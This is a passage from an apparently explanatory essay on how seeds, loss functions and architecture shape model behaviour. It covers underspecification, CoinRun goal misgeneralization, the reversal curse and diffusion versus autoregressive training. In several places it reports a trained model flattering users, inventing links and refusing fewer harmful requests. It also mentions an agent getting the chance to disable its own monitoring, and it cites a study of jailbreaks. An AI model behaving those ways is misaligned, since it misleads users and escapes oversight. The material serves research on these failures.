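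The result is promising for auditing data, but Hadley and Gultepe report it only for teachers biased with a vector. Students of teachers biased by an instruction also acquired the preferences, but the changes inside those students did not resemble the animal's vector. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that even an instruction acts much like a vector and that the student learns a similar one. The two groups used different models and constructed their vectors differently, which may explain the disagreement.

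### Forecasting the effects of preference training

The most ambitious of these methods appears in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a June 2026 paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, to forecast how training on these pairs would change a model.

Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, such as religious language or a refusal. Before the preference training, they ran the model over both answers in every pair and grouped features that tended to be active together. They also clustered the pairs by subject. For each cluster, they measured how much more often a group of features was active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, then subtracted the same measure for the rest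 of the dataset. If the difference is 0.3 inside a cluster and 0.1 outside it, the score is 0.2. The subtraction removes general tendencies, such as longer answers activating more features. Where the score was positive, they predicted that training would make those features more common.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared its answers before and after training. The forecasts had an R² of 0.9, so they accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed. For forecasts tied to particular kinds of prompt, R² was lower, at 0.58, partly because some of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data.

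The R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it was measured on prompts from Dolci itself, and the same features supplied both the forecast and the measurement. Behavior that those features don't capture would appear in neither, so the result doesn't mean that the researchers could foresee 90% of the model's behavior.

The method found effects that ordinary tests could easily miss. Many preferred answers complied with harmful requests, and the trained model became less likely to refuse such requests. Scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed, but the model began to flatter people who asked nonsensical questions about physics. When asked about sensitive topics, it also produced more web links, nearly all of them invented.

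Correcting these problems was harder than finding them. Bhalla and colleagues tried removing examples, changing the reward and altering the model's internal activity during training. Of four behaviors that appeared only with particular prompts, even the best correction gave a statistically significant improvement in just one, the invented links. Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product, Silico, so it has an interest in the method appearing to work well. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which announces both the research and the product, states that the company could not fully remove the flattery about physics, but the paper reports no significant reduction in it.

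To check the method against known answers, the researchers also planted traits in 5% of the prompts, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. After training on this data, the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to a standard set of test questions. A person who read enough of the examples would have noticed all of these traits, as well as the problems in Dolci, which went unnoticed only because 260,000 pairs are too many to read. Bhalla and colleagues do not report a test on data like the owl numbers, where even a patient reader would find nothing.

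Zhao and Zhong looked for measurements that could forecast hidden transfer. For their best one, they measured how the teacher's instruction changed its internal activity, added part of that change to the untrained student, and checked which answers became more likely. Across pairs of traits, the correlation between this measurement and the actual transfer was 0.80 for colors, but only 0.48 for animals and 0.35 for trees. The measurement also requires the teacher's instruction, which someone who has only the numbers would not have. That person could try a long list of possible instructions, but the right trait would have to be on the list.

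An automatic search may remove the need for a list. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a study that recovered a teacher's trait from its data by optimizing a prompt. This is plausible because the teacher's instruction makes the data more probable on average, so a search for wording that does the same could find something similar. Recovering the teacher's trait does not show whether a given student will acquire it. The post *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* states that no method yet reliably predicts which hidden traits a training process will pass on. Such a method would have to account for the student, the fine-tuning method and the number of examples, because with 25,800 lists from the same teacher, one student named cats 3% of the time and another 87%.

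## Behavior on inputs the training data leaves open

Training on lists of numbers doesn't determine what a model should answer when asked for its favorite animal. This is partly why students of the same teacher, a model that favored cats, could differ so much. Every finite dataset has gaps like this, which cause underspecification because functions that agree on all the training examples can still differ on other inputs.

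Inputs that the training data leaves open are a more basic problem for the middle version of the claim than hidden traits are, because better tools may find traits that human readers miss, but no tool can recover an answer that the data doesn't contain.

### Two instruments that always agree

Suppose a weather service trains a tiny network to forecast rain from two instruments. The input $x_1$ is 1 when air pressure is low and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is 1 when humidity is high and 0 otherwise. In the archive, low pressure and high humidity always occur together, and rain follows every time. The network outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and training minimizes the squared error between this output and a target of 1 for rain or 0 for no rain. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the archive perfectly. On a day with low pressure and dry air, the network's forecast is $w_1$, which could be any number.

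The final value of $w_1$ depends on the initial weights. The two inputs are always equal in the archive, so every update changes both weights by the same amount and preserves their difference. A run that starts at 0.4 and −0.2 ends at 0.8 and 0.2, and forecasts 0.8 for the dry day. A run that starts at −0.2 and 0.4 forecasts 0.2. Adding a million more days like those in the archive would not make the two runs end at the same weights, but adding a single dry day with low pressure would, if training continued long enough.

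Design choices can also determine behavior that the training data leaves open. If the pressure gauge reports 2 instead of 1 and both weights start at zero, the pressure weight grows twice as fast, and each unit of it adds twice as much to the forecast. Pressure then contributes 0.8 of the forecast and humidity 0.2. In this simple case of inductive bias, every run that starts near zero will end near this split, although nothing in the archive favors pressure.

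### Equal test scores, different behavior

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on new examples from the training distribution. The paper contrasts this with a more familiar failure, in which a misleading feature helps during training. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The best model for that data has to use the marks, so every run should have the same defect, whereas different runs of an underspecified procedure can have different defects.

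D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic that follows the forecasting model exactly, with only two unknowns: the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$. A growth rate of 0.3 a day fits both $\beta = 1.3$ with $D = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 3% with the first pair and about 40% with the second. When they fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which they started the fit.

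They then looked for the same thing in real networks by retraining them with new seeds. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

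| Test images | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photos | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on the altered images. Most of these spreads are still small in absolute terms. The copies' individual answers varied more than their average scores. Two copies of ResNet-50 typically disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because models that are usually wrong can be wrong in many ways. BiT's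 copies disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet, but they all started from the same pretrained weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much the larger dataset helped.

In a medical example, the researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies performed similarly on the four types of camera in the training data but varied more on a fifth type that was missing from it. Two of the copies had almost identical calibration on the familiar cameras and clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital with the new camera could not have used the standard test results to tell these two copies apart.

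### One language model, fine-tuned a hundred times

The widest differences between seeds come from an earlier study of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs agreed on 93% of answers on average.

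Another test used sentence pairs designed to detect a shortcut, judging that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs, with an average of 19%. The shortcut rarely gave wrong answers on the training sentences, so runs that used it did as well in training as runs that used grammar.

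The runs behaved alike on some inputs. Nearly all of them wrongly classified "The student stopped the doctor" as following from "The student was stopped by the doctor", and no run got more than 4% of such pairs right. Something common to all the runs, in the pretrained weights or the architecture, evidently caused this shared error.

Juneja and colleagues examined these 100 models in 2022. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 paper, reports their finding that the models using the shortcut and those using grammar lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of weights where the loss is low, and moving from one basin to another means passing through weights with a higher loss. The two groups had therefore learned distinct solutions, not stronger and weaker versions of the same one.

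D'Amour and colleagues extended the test to pretraining, using five BERTs that differed only in their pretraining seed and fine-tuning each one 20 times. The pretraining seed also affected which shortcuts the final models used. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, the five pretrained models' scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard, although those six differed in size, architecture and training data. If the benchmark is reliable, this counts against even the weak version of the claim, since a new seed changed the score more than new data did. But the benchmark may be noisy. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) also found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, and they attribute them more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias.

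### The coin at the end of the level

In a well-known example from reinforcement learning, the random seed made little difference. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. In every training level, going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin.

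The agents still picked up many of the moved coins because some lay in their path. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 56% for a program that made random rightward moves and jumps.

Langosco and colleagues found this behavior consistently across several seeds, so comparing seeds would not have revealed the problem. They think agents tend to learn whichever goal is easier, and running right is easier than finding a coin. But the part of the agent that chose actions learned a different substitute from the part that estimated how much reward lay ahead. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, while the part that estimated reward gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall.

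Changing the data corrected the behavior. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level. Agents trained on those levels also found coins in the other four fifths. The training data therefore only had to make running to the end a worse strategy than going for the coin, without covering every position.

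In another game, an agent had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues instead placed the cheese at random within larger and larger regions around the corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide, even though it no longer led them exactly to the cheese, until the region was quite large.

A third experiment rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one of the image's color channels, not that they generally preferred color over shape. The choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with a new seed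 could change an agent's preference, and a few seeds produced very unusual behavior, so a handful of runs can make behavior look more settled than it is.

### Seeds in more recent language models

These experiments are several years old and used networks that are tiny by current standards. Later work has looked for the same effects in pretrained language models and in controlled puzzles.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. Models of the same size had nearly the same overall accuracy, apart from two unstable runs of the largest model, but their individual answers were much less consistent. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement on a four-option question is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means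 that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds of these Pythia models by the KL divergence between their next-token predictions. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, they moved sharply apart as they began to use context, even though their loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. If this trend with size continues, today's far bigger models might agree more closely. For rare words, however, the models' predictions were further apart at the end of training than before it began, when every model gave nearly equal probability to every token.

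In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. They designed the training data so that exactly two rules explained it well, one based on counting and one based on nesting. Each string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them properly, or did neither. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but the wrong nesting. Most models either accepted nearly all of these strings, consistent with the counting rule, or rejected nearly all of them, consistent with the nesting rule. A third, smaller group seemed to use only the first symbol, a method that would have failed on many of the training strings.

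Among models with two or three layers, the seed and other training settings influenced which rule a model followed. The researchers could not have predicted the rule from the million training strings, but they could usually predict how a model would treat the new strings from how it distributed its attention over ordinary ones. When the data leaves a question open, researchers may therefore still be able to answer it by examining the trained network before they see its behavior on such inputs.

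### Why a simpler solution can win

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer a theory of which solution a network will prefer. It comes from singular learning theory, Watanabe's mathematical account of learning in models where many different weights can produce the same function. The inequality for simple and complex solutions given earlier follows from it. In Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' version, each region of similar solutions has a score,

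$$F \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\ell$ is the region's average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Bayesian learning gives each region a probability proportional to $e^{-F}$, so it prefers the region with the lower score.

The complexity term reflects how precisely the weights must be set. With $n$ examples, weights remain plausible only if their loss is within about $1/n$ of the best in the region. Suppose a region has a single weight, $w$, measured from its best value. If the loss rises as $w^2$, then $w$ must be within 0.01 of the best value when $n$ is 10,000, and within 0.001 when $n$ is a million. If the loss rises as $w^4$, the limits are 0.1 and about 0.03. The plausible range shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ in the first case and $n^{-1/4}$ in the second, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. The flatter region counts as simpler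 because its weight can be set less precisely.

Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a shortcut's and a $\lambda$ 5 higher. With 10,000 examples, the lower loss improves the accurate solution's score by 10, but its greater complexity worsens it by 5 × log 10,000, or 46. The shortcut's score is therefore better by 36, which corresponds to odds of $e^{36}$ to 1 in its favor. With 100,000 examples, the lower loss improves the accurate solution's score by 100 and the complexity worsens it by only 58, so the accurate solution has the better score. The two scores are equal at about 55,000 examples.

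If two solutions fit the data equally well, the loss terms cancel and the simpler one is preferred, by a margin that grows with the dataset size $n$. By this reasoning, more CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would only have strengthened the tendency to run right. But a few levels with the coin elsewhere create a difference in loss that can eventually outweigh the difference in complexity.

The theorem concerns Bayesian learning, which considers all possible weights at once. Gradient descent follows a single path from a single starting point, so the theory applies to it only under the hypothesis that more training steps have roughly the effect of more examples. Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers that lend this hypothesis some support. In those transformers, the simple solution generalized and the complex one memorized the training tasks, so the simpler solution isn't always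 the dangerous one.

The 100 BERTs fit this hypothesis less well. If the odds had favored one basin as heavily as in the example, nearly every run would have ended there. Either the two basins had almost the same score, or the starting weights and the order of the training examples mattered more than the score.

### How far shared biases and broader data close the gaps

Many functions may fit the data, but training need not be equally likely to find each one. If the networks people use all have much the same inductive bias, the data may determine their behavior in practice, even on inputs it doesn't cover. A good deal of evidence supports this. Llama and Mamba generalize alike at equal loss, and diffusion models trained on non-overlapping sets of photographs generate nearly identical new faces. The CoinRun agents ran to the right with every seed, and nearly all the BERT models got the same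 passive sentences wrong.

A forecaster who has studied earlier networks could learn how they tend to generalize and combine that with knowledge of the data. This would preserve much of the middle version for practical purposes, but the forecaster would have to know the networks' bias as well as the data. It also does little to help developers, since the bias that networks share may favor the wrong answer, as it did in CoinRun.

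When two solutions are about equally easy to learn, the shared bias doesn't clearly favor either, and the seed determines which one a network learns. This probably happened with the color channels, the parentheses, and the BERTs that used either grammar or word overlap. At best, the forecaster could predict the range of outcomes, such as an accuracy between 0% and 66%, which isn't enough for someone deploying one particular model.

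Broader data is the more dependable remedy. McCoy and colleagues suggested it for BERT, along with models that have stronger inductive biases, and the moved coins in CoinRun show that a small amount of new data can be enough. A large web corpus also separates many features without anyone planning it, because it will include a description of a dry day with low pressure somewhere. To close a gap deliberately, however, developers first have to notice that two features always coincide. The CoinRun researchers knew this because they had arranged it, but nobody can list all the features that happen to coincide in a corpus of trillions of words.

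### Rare inputs

The remaining gaps are mostly in situations that rarely or never occur in the training data, and the training objective does little to close them because it weights each input by its frequency. Suppose a shortcut fails in a situation that occurs once in 5,000 examples, and each failure adds 5 units of loss. The average loss rises by only 0.001, the same gap as in the worked example. If the complexity gap is also 5, Bayesian learning would still favor the shortcut after 10,000 examples, which would include about two such cases. If the situation occurs once in a million examples, Bayesian learning would favor the accurate solution only after about 17 million examples.

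Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the problem either. A test set of 10,000 examples from the same distribution has about a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million case, while an assistant that has 10 million conversations a day would encounter about ten such cases daily. Some of the most serious decisions an AI system could face are even rarer. During training, an agent may never have had a real opportunity to disable its own monitoring, so its behavior when it gets one depends on how it generalizes from other situations.

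Refusing dangerous requests is a less extreme case, because developers train models to do it. Even so, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that how often a model refuses harmful requests depends strongly on its pretraining data, while which ones it refuses depends more on the individual pretraining run. Someone who knew the data could therefore estimate the refusal rate reasonably well and still not know which harmful requests the model would answer.

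D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for every behavior that matters, using inputs designed for the purpose, because good performance on the training distribution doesn't guarantee those behaviors. The results apply only to the model tested, so a developer who retrains on the same data with a new seed has to run the tests again.

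## When loss or architecture changes behavior and the data stays fixed

A new loss function or architecture can change behavior in the same direction on every run, whereas a new seed changes it by chance. This makes loss and architecture stronger alternatives to the data as explanations of what models do. The best-known example concerns facts that a language model can recall in only one order.

### The reversal curse

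In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented people. One group of statements put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne") and another put the name first. Each group had 30 facts, each worded 30 ways. For the description-first facts, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. For the name-first facts, it gave the right description 50% of the time when prompted with the name. When prompted with the description, it never gave the right name and assigned it no higher probability than a random name.

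Larger models, other training settings and more examples did not help. Neither did adding facts in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements are reversible. Models can make the inference, since they easily reverse a statement in the prompt, but they fail when the fact is stored in their weights.

The probability of a name $A$ and a description $B$ occurring together can be written in two ways:

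$$p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(B)\,p(A \mid B)$$

If the name always comes before the description, left-to-right training fits the probability of each name and the probability of each description given the name. In principle, these also determine the probability of each name given a description. With 30 equally common names and a different description for each, Bayes' theorem gives the right name a probability of 1. But the network would have to check the description against every name it has learned, and no training example trains it to do that.

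A person who reads the statements can answer in both directions, so the reversal curse is evidence against predicting a model's behavior from the facts its data describes. It doesn't show that the loss function matters. When every training fact puts the name first, the model never sees a prompt that begins with the description, so the failure could be another case where the data doesn't determine the output. Showing that the loss matters would require training on the same text with a different loss and getting a different answer.

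Released models can't provide that test. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. As Berglund and colleagues acknowledge, nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in its training data.

### Predicting different words from the same text

In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) kept the text the same and changed which tokens the model had to predict from which. Their method hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, anywhere from none to all, and trains the model to restore them from the rest. The loss on each hidden token is still cross-entropy. When the name is hidden and the description after it is visible, the model practices predicting the name from the description, which left-to-right training never requires.

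The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Task | Left to right, trained order | Left to right, reversed | Random hiding, trained order | Random hiding, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up pairs of symbols | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Invented biographies | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14 | 4.3 | 11 | 7.9 |

The gain is complete in the artificial task but small on real text, where performance in the trained order also fell by three points. The control is reasonable but imperfect. The main runs paired each method with an architecture designed for it, although Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results with a single architecture.

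Hiding a fixed share of the tokens instead scored only about 20% in either direction on the symbol pairs, partly because a long name was rarely hidden in full. Random hiding also helped beyond recall, in a puzzle where two paths lead away from a starting point and the model must write out the one that reaches a given goal. Left-to-right training scored 50%, the same as guessing the first step, while random hiding scored 100%.

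In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM answered about 80% of reversed questions correctly and Llama answered none. The two models differ in too many ways for that to prove much, but changing how Llama was fine-tuned raised its score by about 70 points.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested which words training must hide for a model to learn to reverse facts. They showed models some facts in both directions and others in only one. Models trained to restore hidden words could reverse 60% to 100% of the one-direction facts, depending on the dataset. When the researchers never hid the entity that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test.

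The trained models also showed little sign of representing a fact and its reverse as the same fact. Their internal representations of the two were far apart, and a simple classifier often could not tell a reversed pair from some pairs of different facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

### Whether this is a change of loss or of data

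One method in that study makes the repair hard to classify. For a left-to-right model, the researchers put a copy of each sentence with a gap in it before the complete sentence, then trained the model to predict the complete sentence one token at a time. They changed only the training text and kept the usual loss function and architecture.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also repaired the failure by changing the training data. They added a reversed copy of each training string, keeping chosen parts, such as names, in their normal order. In the symbol task, Kitouni and colleagues found that reversing every token did not help with the reversed questions, because names of several tokens then came out backwards too.

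Developers can therefore describe hiding tokens, like label smoothing, as a change to the loss or to the data. If "data" means pairs of inputs and labels, hiding different tokens creates different data, and someone who claims that a model is its dataset can accept all these results. But people who make that claim, or who want to audit a dataset, usually mean the text that developers collected. In that sense, the same data produced a model that answers no reversed questions and a model that answers all of them.

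### How the architecture affects the repair

Practice at the missing prediction is only part of the explanation. Suppose training hides the first word of "Alice's child is Bob", so the model learns to predict Alice when Bob is to the right of the gap. In "Bob's parent is ___", Bob is to the left, and the loss function doesn't require what the model learned in one position to carry over to the other.

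Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, studied this in a transformer with one layer. There, a visible word $B$ at position $j$ raises the score of a candidate word $A$ for the gap at position $i$ by

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

where $Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly $B$ suggests $A$, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is how much attention the gap pays to position $j$. Training in one order increases $Y_{A,B}$. If $Y_{A,B}$ is 5 and the attention is 0.8, the word adds 4 to the score. If the attention falls to 0.3 in the reversed sentence, it still adds 1.5.

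This works only if $Y_{A,B}$ is the same wherever $B$ appears, which depends on how the architecture represents word order. Older transformers add a position vector to each word, so the stored evidence changes with position. Newer ones mostly use relative encodings, which affect attention but not the stored evidence.

The researchers trained such models on strings containing a lowercase letter and its capital, always in that order, and changed only the encoding. The table shows the percentage of lowercase letters that the models restored in strings of ten symbols. RoPE and ALiBi are relative encodings. RoPE rotates the vectors that determine attention, and ALiBi adds a bonus or penalty for distance.

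| Encoding of position | Trained order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 98.3 | 11.5 |
| RoPE | 99.3 | 43.1 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 99.8 |

A left-to-right model trained on the same strings scored 99.8% in the trained order and 0% in reverse. The models in the table had the same data, the same hidden-word loss and nearly the same accuracy on familiar strings, so this is an unusually clean, though very small, case of architecture determining behavior. Jeon and colleagues found that fine-tuning LLaDA, a large language model trained to predict hidden words, in one order steadily raised the probability of the right answer in the reverse order, though it stayed lower than in the trained order.

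### Diffusion and left-to-right training on a small corpus

Random hiding is also the basis of diffusion language models, which generate text by starting with every token hidden and filling them in over many steps. Because good text is running short, developers have begun to compare these models with left-to-right models to see which learn more from a limited amount of it.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 left-to-right models and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text, for up to 800 passes. The two kinds of model differed in what they predicted and in whether a token could draw on later ones. After one pass over 100 million tokens, at the settings recommended for a single pass, the left-to-right model had a loss of 7.07 on new text, against 10.65 for the diffusion model. Left-to-right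 models reached their best loss, 3.71, after 50 passes and then began to overfit. Diffusion models were still improving at 500 passes, when their loss was 3.55.

If anything, the loss comparison understates the diffusion models' advantage, because their figure is an upper bound on their loss, while the left-to-right figure is exact. The settings also came from earlier work on left-to-right models, which may have favored those models. The diffusion models did better on most benchmarks too. With 500 million tokens, for example, they answered 79% of the questions in SciQ, a science test, compared with 68% for the left-to-right models, although the two kinds were about equal on a test of physical common sense.

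Diffusion's advantage depends on text being scarce. The computing it needed to catch up grew roughly as the 2.17th power of the number of unique tokens, so ten times as much text raises it about 150-fold. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in models with a billion weights that each processed 96 billion tokens, counting repeats. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a left-to-right model trained on 1.5 billion. When text was plentiful, left-to-right models stayed ahead throughout training.

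If Betker's claim is right, we would expect such differences to fade as networks grow and train for longer. Ni and colleagues trained models on a fixed billion tokens of text and found that the diffusion models overtook the others earlier as size rose from 1 to 8 billion weights.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Prabhudesai and colleagues credit the many orders in which a diffusion model learns to predict the same passage. When they trained left-to-right models on 16 orderings of each text, the loss came close to the diffusion model's. Hiding some input tokens or randomly switching off parts of the attention did not help.

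Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* after training models with 0.6 billion weights for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. In the table, dropout means randomly switching off parts of the network during training, here in the layers that process each token separately.

| Training | Average accuracy on six benchmarks (%) |
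|---|---|
| Left to right | 46.8 |
| Left to right, with random input tokens hidden | 48.0 |
| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Left to right, with a stronger penalty on large weights | 50.0 |
| Left to right, with 10% dropout | 51.3 |

Hiding some of the input while leaving the next-token loss unchanged produced almost all of diffusion's gain, and ordinary dropout did even better. This suggests that the diffusion loss itself contributes little, and that diffusion helps mainly by stopping the network from memorizing a corpus it sees repeatedly. Ni and colleagues also found that such noise helps left-to-right models, but not enough to match diffusion models.

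The studies used very different amounts of text, and Prabhudesai and colleagues tried dropout only in the attention, where Gao and colleagues also saw little benefit. The table doesn't include a diffusion model with the extra dropout, so it can't show which method can reach higher accuracy. Whichever group is right about the cause, a choice other than the text raised accuracy by several points.

A smaller experiment shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each kind on 50 million tokens of simple children's stories and generated 1,000 samples from each. Only 3.3% of the left-to-right samples had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion samples. Nearly all the left-to-right samples began with "Once".

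The loss may not explain this large difference in variety, because the diffusion model also had 32% more weights, a different sampling method and a penalty on repetition, and there was only one run of each model. The diffusion samples also tended to start in the middle of a scene, and one reached "Once upon a time" only after some dialogue. The diffusion model may have been producing excerpts while the other model produced beginnings. If so, much of the difference in variety does not reflect what the two models learned about stories.

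### Why a fixed-size memory can't copy long strings

The architectures in these comparisons were all transformers. In a separate comparison, Llama and the state-space model Mamba transferred to other texts almost equally well at equal loss. They differ much more on tasks that require repeating something from earlier in the prompt.

A transformer keeps a record of every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text, while a state-space model has only its fixed-size summary. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that this limits copying, by counting. A memory of $m$ bits can be in at most $2^m$ states, and there are $D^L$ strings of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of $D$. If two strings leave the memory in the same state, the model will write the same copy for both and get at least one wrong. On random strings,

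$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{2^m}{D^L}$$

With a 26-letter alphabet, a model with 1,000 bits of memory can copy every string correctly only up to a length of about 212 letters. At 213 letters, it can copy at most 44% of strings correctly, and at 220, fewer than one in ten billion. Neither more training data nor a better loss function can change this.

Real state-space models have much larger memories, so the theorem applies directly only to very long texts. Even 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers could store about 2,000 tokens. Learning to use that space is a separate difficulty. In experiments with random strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as the best fixed-memory model. When models trained on strings of up to 50 letters were tested on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost at once, while the transformers' accuracy fell gradually.

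The transformers seem to copy by finding the previous occurrence of the last few letters and writing whatever followed it. This is also why they make mistakes on passages that repeat themselves.

Jelassi and colleagues also gave released models a phone book and asked for one person's number. Pythia transformers did much better than Mamba models of similar size, although Mamba was better at predicting text from The Pile. Average loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of this ability, because few tokens there depend on looking up an arbitrary detail from far back.

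Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, ran a better-controlled and much larger comparison. They trained models with about 8 billion weights on the same data with the same settings. The five tasks in the table test common sense and school science. The MMLU column is for the usual form of that test, in which the prompt gives five solved examples and the model answers with a letter.

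| Training tokens | Model | Average on five tasks (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 trillion | Transformer | 67.9 | 46.3 |
| 1.1 trillion | Mamba-2 | 68.6 | 29.2 |
| 3.5 trillion | Transformer | 68.1 | 50.1 |
| 3.5 trillion | Mamba-2 | 70.6 | 48.7 |

After 1.1 trillion tokens, the two models performed equally well on the five tasks but were 17 points apart on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The gap nearly closed with more data. The phone-book task stayed hard for the state-space models however much they were trained. The Llama and Mamba comparison scored the text of the MMLU answers rather than their letters, which may be one reason it found so little difference between the architectures.

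### Hybrid models

If the problem is a missing mechanism, adding a small amount of that mechanism might fix it. Waleffe and colleagues built a hybrid with 4 attention layers out of 56, and it beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. A version extended to handle long prompts looked up numbers perfectly in a phone book of more than 150,000 tokens.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with 7 billion weights and up to 6 trillion tokens. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer, with recurrent ones. Transformers have difficulty tracking a changing state, such as which cup hides a ball after a long series of swaps, but the recurrent layers can do it. The paper also proves that a mixture of the two kinds of layer can solve some problems related to running code that neither kind can solve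 alone.

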